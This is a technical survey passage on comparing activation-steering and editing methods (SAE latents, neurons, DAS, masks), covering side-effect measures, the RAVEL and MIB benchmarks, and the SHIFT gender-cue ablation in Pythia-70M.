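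A steering method's measured effect can depend on the output quality an evaluation requires. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the largest effect each method achieves while its outputs stay above a threshold on a 100-point quality scale. On a test of emotions, raising the threshold from 75 to 90 reduced the effects of two of the stronger methods by 91 and 94 percentage points. The effect of one weak method did not change because its outputs already met the higher threshold.

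The remedy is to plot each intervention's side effect against its target effect over the whole sweep of strengths. Yang, Jiang and colleagues did this for 23 methods, two of which add SAE decoder vectors, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), and found that side effects generally rose with the target effect. If one intervention's curve lies below the other's throughout, that intervention is more specific. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much target effect the user needs. A sweep takes many runs, which is one reason Duan tries to forecast side effects before intervening.

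Researchers should measure side effects on data they did not use to pick the strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) added directions for seven behaviours to four chat models. Each time, Raj picked the setting with the largest target effect among those that appeared to lower accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks by no more than a fixed limit. With a limit of one percentage point, 23 of the 24 chosen settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the accuracy limit again. With a limit of three points, 44 of 55 did. Raj used a cautious statistical test, so some of these failures may be noise rather than real damage. Even so, the target effects held up on new data much better than the claims of low damage.

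### Matching the size of the change

Someone choosing an intervention needs a comparison at equal target effect. A comparison at equal size shows whether one kind of unit produces more target effect for the same amount of disturbance, and the result depends on how one measures size.

The simplest measure of an edit's strength is the norm of $h'-h$. For a fair comparison, the norms of the neuron edit and the SAE edit have to come from the same place in the network. If the SAE reads the residual stream, zeroing neuron $k$ changes the stream by $-n_k v_k$, so the norm of the neuron edit is $|n_k|\,\lVert v_k\rVert$, not $|n_k|$. Because activation norms also differ between layers and models, Raj divides the norm of the edit by the average activation norm at that layer.

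Two edits of equal length can still disturb the output very differently. A measure that takes this into account is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which is zero if nothing has changed. For a small edit of length $c$ along a unit direction $v$, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the approximation

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

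where $F$ is now the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Fixing $c$ leaves $v^\top F v$ free to vary, so they adjust the strength of each direction until the divergence on a set of neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. The neutral prompts have nothing to do with the target behaviour. Matching on them holds one side effect constant and compares the target effects, the reverse of the comparison in the invented table.

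Zhang and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can change a result. They rescaled their least-squares edits to match, in strength, the encoder's edits to the same 12 latents. The encoder's edit made Llama 3.1 8B switch between "is" and "are" on 175 of 304 new inputs. The least-squares edit caused all but 11 of these switches when matched on total length, and all of them when matched on KL divergence. But on 24 inputs about gender agreement, the two edits agreed most closely when length was matched separately at each token. KL matching also had an advantage in this experiment because it used the model's outputs on the inputs being evaluated, including the answers.

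Matching can fail, and the failures are unlikely to be random. In a test with edits built to differ more from the encoder's, Zhang's group matched only 16 of 40 gender inputs on KL divergence. Across their experiments, searching a wider range of strengths matched many of the inputs that had failed, and these generally showed larger disagreements than the inputs matched at first. A comparison that drops unmatched inputs without reporting them may therefore leave out those with larger disagreements. Repeating the match at other sizes also helps. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) used one main KL budget and two others, and the ranking of its methods stayed the same.

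### Matching the layers

Many studies remove a direction at every layer but edit latents at only one, so a change of the same total size is spread across layers in the first case and concentrated in the second. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan found that an apparent advantage of SAE latents over an ordinary dense direction on Gemma-2 9B reversed once both acted at the same layer.

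The dense direction does not always do better when both methods act on the same layers. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares editing groups of SAE latents at four layers of Gemma-2 2B with adding a dense direction at those layers. The dense direction had the higher peak effect on one task. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, every nonzero strength of the dense direction pushed perplexity out of the allowed range, while some settings of the latent edits remained usable.

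### Random units and unedited reconstructions

Ablating almost any large set of units does some damage, so the damage from ablating the chosen units should be compared with the damage from ablating a control set. The control set should resemble the chosen set in everything except its connection with the target. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares each set of latents with 20 random sets of the same size whose latents are active about as often and as strongly. Without this matching, ablating a control set could appear to do no damage because most latents are inactive on any given text. Control neurons should likewise come from the same layer as the chosen neurons and have similar activations.

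Ablating random latents can have almost no effect even when they match the chosen latents in activation strength. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), ablating such controls left the tested token's rank nearly unchanged in at least 99.96 per cent of cases. This rules out activation strength as the explanation for the effects of the chosen latents. It provides little evidence about other behaviours, so a comparison of side effects has to test the random units for them too.

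For directions, the usual control is a random vector of the same length. In high-dimensional spaces such a vector is almost perpendicular to the real direction, so it is a weak control. Luo and colleagues' *SteerCheck* also tests a stricter one, which randomly reassigns which example counts as positive in each pair that defined the direction, then averages the differences again. On Qwen3-14B, none of 320 random directions matched the real direction's effect on sycophancy, but 4 of 320 shuffled ones exceeded it. All four had a cosine above 0.8 with the real direction. Because a shuffled direction can contain much of the original, Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result.

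Random directions can also be used to set the threshold for damage. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested each fact along with closely related facts and general knowledge. For example, one chemistry question was about how long a sample's magnetisation takes to decay to a certain level. The related question was about the relaxation time in the same experiment, and the general question was about which of Newton's laws describes inertia. The thresholds for an effect on the target fact and for damage to related facts and general knowledge were the 95th percentiles of the changes that random directions caused. An intervention strength is "clean" if it passes the target threshold without crossing either damage threshold.

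At layer 7 of Qwen3-1.7B, the best type of learned direction had a clean strength in 12.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 per cent for random directions. The random figure is that high partly because each random direction gets two chances, one with a positive sign and one with a negative. Without this control, a reader would credit the learned directions with the full 12.3 per cent, when they improved on random directions by only 3.4 percentage points.

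SAE interventions that replace activations with a reconstruction also need the unedited reconstruction as a baseline. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* measures each method's gain relative to its own pathway at zero strength. Even when the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back, an unedited run is a useful check on the code.

### What each measure of side effects misses

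A common test for side effects is accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. Most of these subjects have little in common with the target of the intervention, but the overlaps that cause side effects are likely to be largest between related features. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) therefore separates general specificity from "control specificity", which measures whether the intervention preserves properties close to the target. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction that reduced sycophancy in Llama 3 8B passed the usual one-sided test but also made the model agree less with true statements. The *RAVEL* benchmark includes a similar check. Its Cause score measures whether an edit changes the target attribute, and its Iso score measures whether the entity's other attributes stay the same.

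Multiple-choice tests also miss damage to longer answers. In Raj's study, settings chosen to keep scores on three such benchmarks within three points of the baseline lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 10.2 points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 settings. In a separate test of open-ended answers, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed to stop writing within 4,096 tokens, which a test that checks only one answer letter cannot detect.

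One measure of side effects is how much an edit raises the model's loss on ordinary text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token, averaged over a large body of text. The average covers many topics but hides damage to rare ones. If a topic makes up one token in a thousand and the edit raises the loss on it by 2, a severe increase, the average rises by only 0.002. Part of the increase may also be the intended effect, since a model edited to remove its knowledge of French should predict French text badly. Researchers can address both problems by removing target text from the sample and reporting the loss on related topics separately. Even then, the model always sees the correct preceding text, so the loss doesn't show how its own mistakes would build up.

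**Perplexity** on a fixed text is the exponential of the average loss, so it misses whatever the average loss misses. In the example above, it would rise by 0.2 per cent. It did show a side effect in Raj's study, where the same settings that preserved scores on the three benchmarks raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6 per cent on average. Some papers instead report the perplexity of text written by the edited model, as scored by another model. This figure can be misleadingly low, because text that repeats one phrase over and over is easy to predict.

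**Coherence of the output.** Coherence scores, usually assigned by another language model, catch broken or repetitive text but not fluent text that is wrong or irrelevant. On Gemma-2 2B, one of the strongest methods that Yang and colleagues tested lowered fluency by only 0.07 but relevance to the instruction by 0.48, both on a scale from 0 to 2. Judges can also be unreliable. In *SteerCheck*, Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge of open-ended answers with human raters and found agreement of 0.56, where 1 is perfect, which they considered too low to support firm conclusions.

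Averaging several measures into one number can also hide side effects, because improvements on some measures cancel out damage on others. Yang's group found that weak interventions sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. Such improvements are side effects too. The group's ranking of methods also changed from one measure to another, especially on the smaller of their two models, so a claim that latents are more specific than neurons may hold for one measure but not another.

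## Changing one attribute of an entity and leaving the others alone

A language model's activation vector for Paris encodes both that the city is in Europe and that its language is French. Huang and colleagues' *RAVEL* benchmark is a hard test of specificity because it checks whether changing one attribute of an entity also changes that entity's other attributes. Several groups have used it to compare edits to hidden dimensions, which they call neurons, with edits to trained directions and SAE latents.

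### Moving Paris to Asia

The experimenter runs the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and saves the activation at the last token of "Tokyo". The experimenter then runs the model on the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and, at the last token of "Paris", replaces the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the continent with its value from the Tokyo run. If that part does encode the continent, the model answers "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same edit on the prompt "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French", so an answer of "Japanese" is a side effect.

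Suppose that an edit copies attribute $A$ from a source entity $E'$ (Tokyo) to a base entity $E$ (Paris), and that entities of this type have $k$ attributes. Write $A_E$ for the value of $A$ for entity $E$. The two basic scores are

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A)=\Pr\big[\text{answer about } A \text{ is } A_{E'}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Pr\big[\text{answer about } B \text{ is } B_E\big],$$

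where each probability is the share of edited test prompts with that answer. Cause measures the target effect, and a high Iso means few side effects. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

Because the Disentangle score averages Cause and Iso, an edit that does nothing would score about 48. Its Cause is near zero, but its Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy, which is 94 to 97 per cent on the prompts that Huang and colleagues kept for Llama2-7B. Copying the entire activation vector, which changes every attribute at once, scored 40.5. A score therefore has to be clearly above 50 to be good evidence that a method can change one attribute and leave the others alone.

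The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes each. The attributes for cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. One version of the test uses entities that did not appear in training, and another uses entities from training in new prompt templates.

### How each method decides what to copy

All the methods edit the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They differ in what units they divide the activation into and how they choose which units to edit.

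Differential Binary Masking, or DBM, works with the hidden dimensions as they are. It learns one number $m_i$ for each dimension and, during training, blends the base activation $h$ with the source activation $h^*$:

$$h'_i = \big(1-\sigma(m_i/T)\big)\,h_i + \sigma(m_i/T)\,h^*_i .$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. As training proceeds, the temperature $T$ falls towards zero, which pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The finished mask copies some dimensions completely and leaves the others unchanged. Training favours masks that make the edited model give the source entity's answer, and a penalty keeps the number of copied dimensions small.

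Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) has the same training goal, but its subspace is not tied to the existing axes. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace, the edit is

$$h' = h + W^\top W\,(h^* - h).$$

This often means editing far more than a single feature direction. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, and one of the two largest sizes scored best for most attributes. DBM also has a multi-task form which, like that of DAS, is trained to leave the entity's other attributes unchanged.

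Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and the SAE both learn their units without labels. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type. To find the relevant latents, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute's value from the latents, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. They copied the latents that received enough weight in the classifier, and did the same with the principal components.

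### Scores on Llama2-7B

The table gives Disentangle scores in per cent, averaged over the five types of entity.

| Method | Training uses the results of edits | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | no | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | no | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | no | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | no | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over hidden dimensions (DBM) | yes | 52.2 | 49.8 |
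| Multi-task mask | yes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Trained subspace (DAS) | yes | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | yes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE latents scored about as well as an edit that does nothing, and the plain mask over hidden dimensions scored only slightly better. Only the trained subspaces scored well above that level in both versions of the test.

Separate Cause and Iso scores are more informative than the average. For unseen cities, averaged over the six attributes, they were:

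| Method | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Mask over hidden dimensions | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Multi-task mask | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The comparison between the two multi-task methods comes closest to a fair test of directions against hidden dimensions, because both had the same training goal and ended with similar target effects (57.1 for the subspace and 59.9 for the mask). The edited model gave the wrong answer about other attributes in about 10 per cent of cases with the subspace and 36 per cent with the mask. Directions therefore had far fewer side effects for a similar target effect, as the theory predicts.

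Plain DAS did not have that advantage. Its Iso was slightly lower than the plain mask's, although its target effect was larger. Its training did not penalize side effects, and with hundreds of directions it could copy much more than the target attribute. The multi-task version's low side effects therefore come as much from its training goal as from the use of directions. That goal limits side effects only on the attributes the experimenter lists, which are the same attributes used to compute Iso.

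Multi-task training can also produce edits that have little effect. On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90.2 but a Cause of only 8.8.

The high average Iso of the SAE latents has a similar explanation. Their edits to the continent of unseen cities had an Iso of 82.5 but succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time. The latents and the mask had nearly equal target effects on two attributes. For a city's country, Cause was 70.0 for the latents and 70.6 for the mask, and Iso was 40.4 and 44.8. For a verb's past tense, Cause was 87.3 and 88.7, and Iso was 15.4 and 16.3. At nearly equal strength, then, editing the latents changed other attributes about as much as editing the hidden dimensions, or slightly more.

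This comparison is seriously confounded by how the mask and the SAE latents were chosen. Training adjusted the mask based on the model's answer after each copy, whereas the classifier that picked the latents used only activations. Guo and colleagues' experiments showed that latents that predict an attribute well may have little effect on the answer. The low Cause scores could therefore reflect a poor choice of latents rather than a poor dictionary.

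### Learning the same mask over latents

Learning the same kind of mask over SAE latents and over hidden dimensions removes the confound. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) did this in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. Because GPT-2 small is a weak model, they included five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent it could correctly identify, which left 40. They trained each mask to change the country and preserve the continent, or the reverse.

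They tested four public SAEs. OpenAI's keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents, and Bloom's has the standard design. Apollo Research trained its two SAEs end to end, meaning that training also penalised changes to the model's output. For one of them, it penalised changes to later layers as well. The table gives Disentangle scores for edits to the country and the percentage of city facts the model still got right when it ran on each SAE's unedited reconstruction. Disentangle scores for edits to the continent were within five points of the country scores.

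| Units | Layer 1: score | Layer 1: facts kept | Layer 5: score | Layer 5: facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimensions | 71 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 95 | 70 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 56 | 64 | 77 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 54 | 67 | 44 | 83 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end with later layers | 59 | 1 | 44 | 84 |

When selection was equalised, the best SAE roughly matched the hidden dimensions, and the other three SAEs did worse. DAS did far better than all of them.

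However, the hidden-dimension baseline is weaker than its score of 71 suggests. At layer 1, the mask for the country copied 89 per cent of the dimensions. It got the country right in 96 per cent of cases but preserved the continent in only 46 per cent. The mask for the continent copied just 12 per cent of the dimensions. It preserved the country in 97 per cent of cases and got the new continent right in 48 per cent. Copying every dimension for the country and none for the continent would give similar numbers if about half of the city pairs shared a continent. OpenAI's SAE shows the same pattern, so the two may have tied because neither separated the attributes much. DAS scored over 90 per cent on both attributes, which shows that GPT-2 small represents them separately enough for a linear edit to change one without usually changing the other.

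The test set was also small, and its edits involved the same 40 cities as the training set.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on larger models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They learned masks over hidden dimensions, principal components, and the latents of public SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark includes a part of *RAVEL* that covers the continent, country and language of cities. Half of the test prompts are about the attribute the edit targets and half are about another, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. An edit that does nothing would again score about 50.

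A second task uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four lettered options. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the correct option (the answer order) and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct option is second in the original question and fourth in another question that uses different letters. Copying only the answer order from the other question should make the model choose the original question's fourth letter. If the model gives the other question's letter instead, the edit has copied the answer itself as well as its position.

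The scores below are averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | Hidden dimensions | SAE latents | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| Country | Gemma-2 | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
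| Language | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |
| Answer order | Gemma-2 | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Answer order | Llama-3.1 | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Answer letter | Gemma-2 | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1 | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |

Averaged over layers, the SAE latents scored below the hidden dimensions in every row, by 1 to 4 points on the city attributes and 6 to 12 on the multiple-choice questions. DAS had the best average in every row. The best-layer scores may matter more in practice, because someone choosing an intervention can pick the layer. On those scores, the latents' largest lead over the hidden dimensions was one point, for continent and language on Gemma-2.

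*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) later added a control to the multiple-choice task by copying a random subspace of the same size as the trained one. The random subspace scored 33 on answer order for both models. On Gemma-2, the hidden dimensions scored 30 points above this baseline, the latents 18 and DAS 44.

Results were similar on ARC, a set of grade-school science exam questions. For answer order, the mask over latents scored 54 on Gemma-2 and 55 on Llama-3.1, compared with 63 and 69 for hidden dimensions and 76 and 74 for DAS. Carrying the one in two-digit addition was the only task on which the methods hardly differed on Gemma-2, and all of them performed at about chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not compute a carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

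The latents failed to beat hidden dimensions even when the same procedure selected both, so the confound in the original *RAVEL* comparison does not explain their failure. DAS still has an advantage over the two masks because it shapes its directions using the results of edits, whereas a mask can only choose among existing units. The comparison shows that good directions exist, but that a dictionary trained on general text does not supply them ready-made.

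### Reconstruction error

One possible reason is that an SAE loses information. DBM, DAS and PCA either rotate the activation or keep its original axes, so they can convert the edited version back exactly. An SAE edit that decodes the latents also adds reconstruction error, so an attribute that the SAE reconstructs badly lowers the Iso score even if the mask never touched it.

The GPT-2 results only partly support this explanation. OpenAI's SAE preserved the most facts at both layers and had the highest score of the four. At layer 5, however, Apollo's two SAEs preserved more facts than Bloom's but scored 20 points lower. At layer 1, the SAE that preserved 1 per cent of the facts outscored one that preserved 56 per cent. Chaudhary and Geiger's measure of lost knowledge evidently misses something that affects the edits.

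Adding the reconstruction error back solves the problem for ordinary ablations but does not help with copying. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include a version of *RAVEL* in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. When they restored the error, the Cause score fell and the Disentangle score often dropped by about 0.02, so they left the error out. A likely reason for the drop is that the restored error comes from the Paris run. If it contains some of the information that Paris is in Europe, restoring it counteracts an edit meant to move Paris to Asia.

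### The choice of SAE

*SAEBench* also shows how much the result depends on the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues learn a mask over latents with the multi-task goal, using 7,000 edits for training and 3,000 for testing. The edits cover three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. As an upper reference point, they trained a subspace and a mask together, which scored 0.87, but with ten passes through the data instead of two.

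Of the seven designs compared, Matryoshka SAEs did best within the usual range of sparsity. These SAEs learn general and specific latents at the same time, in dictionaries nested inside one another. Larger dictionaries of other designs tend to split general features into many narrow ones. This would matter for *RAVEL* because if a dictionary has latents for French cities and Japanese cities but none for Europe and Asia, a mask cannot change the continent without also affecting the country.

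Results from another SAE design give this explanation less support. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces both feature splitting and absorption, but reports a *RAVEL* score comparable to that of the same SAE without the penalty. The penalty may reduce splitting and absorption too little to improve the score, since Matryoshka SAEs reduce both further. Alternatively, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on *RAVEL* may have another cause.

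SAEs with more than 400 latents active on each token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200, unexpectedly scored higher on *RAVEL*. Karvonen and colleagues hypothesize that an SAE with very few active latents has to represent several concepts with each one. But sparser SAEs often have latents that are easier for people to interpret, so a researcher who chooses an SAE for its clear descriptions may get one that is worse for isolated edits.

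The amount of training data may also matter. An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its mask has more entries to fit. The multiple-choice task in *MIB* has only 110 training examples, compared with 100,000 for *RAVEL*, where the latents' results were much closer to those of the hidden dimensions. But the ARC questions have 2,251 examples, and the gap there was as large as on the multiple-choice task, so a lack of data cannot fully explain it.

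### Units learned without labels can do better

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, provide evidence that the lack of labels in training does not explain why the SAE latents fell behind. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, also learns without labels. It divides activation space into regions and describes each activation by the centre of its region and its offset from that centre along a few local directions. They then learned a mask over these units, as *MIB* does for SAE latents.

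On the six *RAVEL* comparisons, the mixture beat the SAE every time and the hidden dimensions five times. For the continent attribute on Gemma-2, it scored 85.7 at its best layer, compared with 71.7 for the SAE, 69.7 for hidden dimensions and 84.2 for DAS. A mask restricted to the region centres did as well, scoring 86. Cities on one continent may occupy the same parts of activation space, which one region can capture more easily than a sum of many latents. The mixture did less well on multiple-choice questions, scoring 80.2 on Gemma-2 compared with 92.0 for DAS. Its score fell to 39 when it could use only the centres.

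The comparison with SAEs is not quite even, because Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixture to the benchmark's own training data, while the SAEs in *MIB* were trained on general text. Some of the mixture's 14-point lead over the SAE on continent could come from being fitted to thousands of prompts about cities. Even so, labels are clearly not essential for finding units that isolate the continent attribute about as well as DAS does.

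### Country and language

No method did well on every attribute. In *MIB*, even DAS scored no higher than 67 for a city's country at its best layer, and SAE latents, averaged over layers, did no better than doing nothing. Part of the difficulty seems to come from the model rather than the methods. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tested, including multi-task DAS, had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, despite their different training goals, but language and continent could be separated.

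If the model infers a city's language from its country, then an edit that moves Paris to Japan should change the language too. Whether this is a side effect depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone correcting a city's country would probably want the language to change with it, but that change lowers the Iso score.

Other links between attributes are more superficial. When plain DAS changed a city's continent, it also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Time zones have names such as "Asia/Tokyo", so the answer usually starts with the continent's name. Multi-task training removed most of this effect, which suggests that changing the continent in the model does not have to change the time zone.

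Side effects also depend on the layer. For the country direction found with multi-task DAS in Llama2-7B, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, although Cause was already fairly high at layer 8. An early edit can therefore change the target attribute but disturb the others much more than a later edit would.

### Nonlinear training and unlabelled answers

Trained subspaces have improved since *MIB* appeared. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two new variants of DAS that one team submitted to a competition based on the benchmark. The simpler variant passes the rotated activation through a tanh function, which compresses large values, and the other adds a small neural network that operates only during training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler variant averaged 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language across layers, compared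 with 75, 58 and 63 for ordinary DAS. The variant with the extra network scored almost the same as the simpler one.

These are large gains, particularly for the country, but Arad and colleagues are cautious about them. A sufficiently flexible method can learn to compute the right answer itself instead of finding where the model stores it. The simpler variant's gain on *RAVEL* also did not carry over to addition, where it scored 53 and ordinary DAS scored 54. Whether the method found the model's own variable matters a great deal for a claim about how the model represents continents, but it may not matter to someone who only wants a precise edit that works on new inputs.

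Another practical drawback of ordinary DAS is that its training needs the correct answer after every edit. Muratore and Mathis remove this requirement by having the experimenter list the possible answers and state how an edit should transfer them, then using the model's own probabilities on the source prompt as training targets. With the same data and number of training steps, the resulting subspaces were about as good as those from DAS on the multiple-choice task. On *RAVEL* they did worse than DAS for every model and attribute tested, but they beat the other published methods in all but one case. The advantage of trained directions therefore still depends on training with the results of edits, but not on knowing the correct answers in advance.

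Muratore and Mathis also tested whether the directions still worked when the format changed. They took subspaces trained on answer order in Gemma-2 2B and relabelled the options without retraining. Every edit succeeded when both questions used lowercase letters. When the edited question used digits, the model followed the copied position in only 45 to 49 per cent of cases, although it normally answers such questions with 95 per cent accuracy. DAS did no better here than the new method.

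## Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

The *RAVEL* edits replaced one piece of information with another. Deleting a cue that a classifier should not use is simpler, and the side effect to look for is worse performance on the classifier's intended task. Marks and colleagues compared ablating SAE latents with ablating neurons for this purpose in Pythia-70M, with gender as the unwanted cue.

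### Professors and nurses

The experiment uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

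The classifier is linear and takes as input Pythia-70M's residual stream near the end of the network, averaged over the tokens of a biography. Training the classifier does not change the language model.

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) first finds the latents that the classifier depends on. It uses SAEs for the token embeddings and for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. It then uses gradients to estimate how much zeroing each latent would change the classifier's loss on the biased training data, and 67 latents passed the threshold.

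A person then inspects the text on which each latent is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, including one that was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". An optional last step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased data with the latents still ablated.

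SHIFT never uses biographies of female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues compared it with two "skylines" that do. One zeroes the 55 circuit latents that most affect gender accuracy on the balanced data. The other chooses 55 neurons in a similar way and sets each to its average value.

### Reading the scores

Profession accuracy is the share of correct answers. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Half the people in each profession are women, so the target gender accuracy is 50%, the result expected from a classifier that used only profession.

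However, a gender accuracy of 50% does not by itself show that the intervention worked. A classifier that always answered "professor" would also score 50% on gender, and 50% on profession. The damage would show in its worst-group accuracy, the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups, which would be zero.

The first two scores also show where the errors fall. Let $P$ be profession accuracy and $G$ gender accuracy, in per cent. With four groups of equal size, the average accuracy is

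$$P + G - 50 \quad\text{where the cue agrees,}\qquad P - G + 50 \quad\text{where it misleads.}$$

The gender cue points to the correct profession for male professors and female nurses, and to the wrong one for female professors and male nurses. These formulas give the last two columns of the table.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Cue agrees | Cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
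| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 latents chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Ablating the neurons hardly lowered accuracy on the groups where the gender cue agrees with the profession. It did worse overall than ablating the latents because it left much of the cue in place, as the gender accuracy of 73.2 shows. Ablating the latents lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the groups where the cue agrees, but a classifier trained on all four groups scores no higher there. Losing a helpful cue should lower accuracy by roughly this much, so the drop is not much evidence of damage to the profession signal.

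The neuron result is therefore a weak target effect, and says little about side effects at equal strength.

SHIFT's 13-point lead in worst-group accuracy over the latents chosen with labels is also uncertain. If accuracy averages 84.2 over the two groups where the cue misleads, neither group can be below 68.4, yet the reported worst-group accuracy is 62.9. The worst-group figures may come from a somewhat different sample of biographies.

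### Testing the neuron comparison

The missing experiment is to ablate more neurons until gender accuracy also reaches 54, and then compare the damage. Ablating equal numbers of neurons and latents does not make the two interventions equally strong. In the same paper's experiments on verb agreement, removing an ability took hundreds of neurons but only a few latents.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe testing from 1 to 200 neurons and choosing the number that gave the best profession accuracy. But their neuron scores match those of Marks and colleagues to the first decimal place in all three columns. They may have reused the earlier figures, so the sweep is weak evidence that more neurons would not have helped. They also give no curve of gender accuracy against profession accuracy.

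The two skylines also used different kinds of ablation, zero for latents and mean for neurons, and this choice can change the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier starts at −1, adds 2 if the biography is about a woman, and adds 0.5 for a nurse or subtracts 0.5 for a professor. It predicts "nurse" if the total is positive. Zeroing the gender term gives −0.5 for nurses and −1.5 for professors, so the classifier labels everyone a professor. Replacing the term with its average of 1 gives 0.5 for nurses and −0.5 for professors, so the classifier labels everyone correctly.

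In this example, zero ablation and mean ablation both remove gender and keep all the information about profession, but zeroing also shifts the total for everyone. The comparison therefore favored the neurons, which were mean-ablated, and mean ablation might have improved the latents' worst-group accuracy. Retraining can also correct such a shift, which may partly explain why it helped SHIFT so much.

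Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could not tell what the neurons represented. One neuron, for example, was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on tokens in sentences with capital letters or numbers. Human raters gave the 30 most influential neurons in this task an average interpretability score of 36.0 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the 30 most influential latents.

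When no balanced data exist, latents have a practical advantage because a person can find the gender latents by reading about them. This advantage applies to choosing what to ablate, and ablating a neuron that nobody can describe might still be precise. The candidates also included both MLP neurons and hidden dimensions of the attention output and the residual stream.

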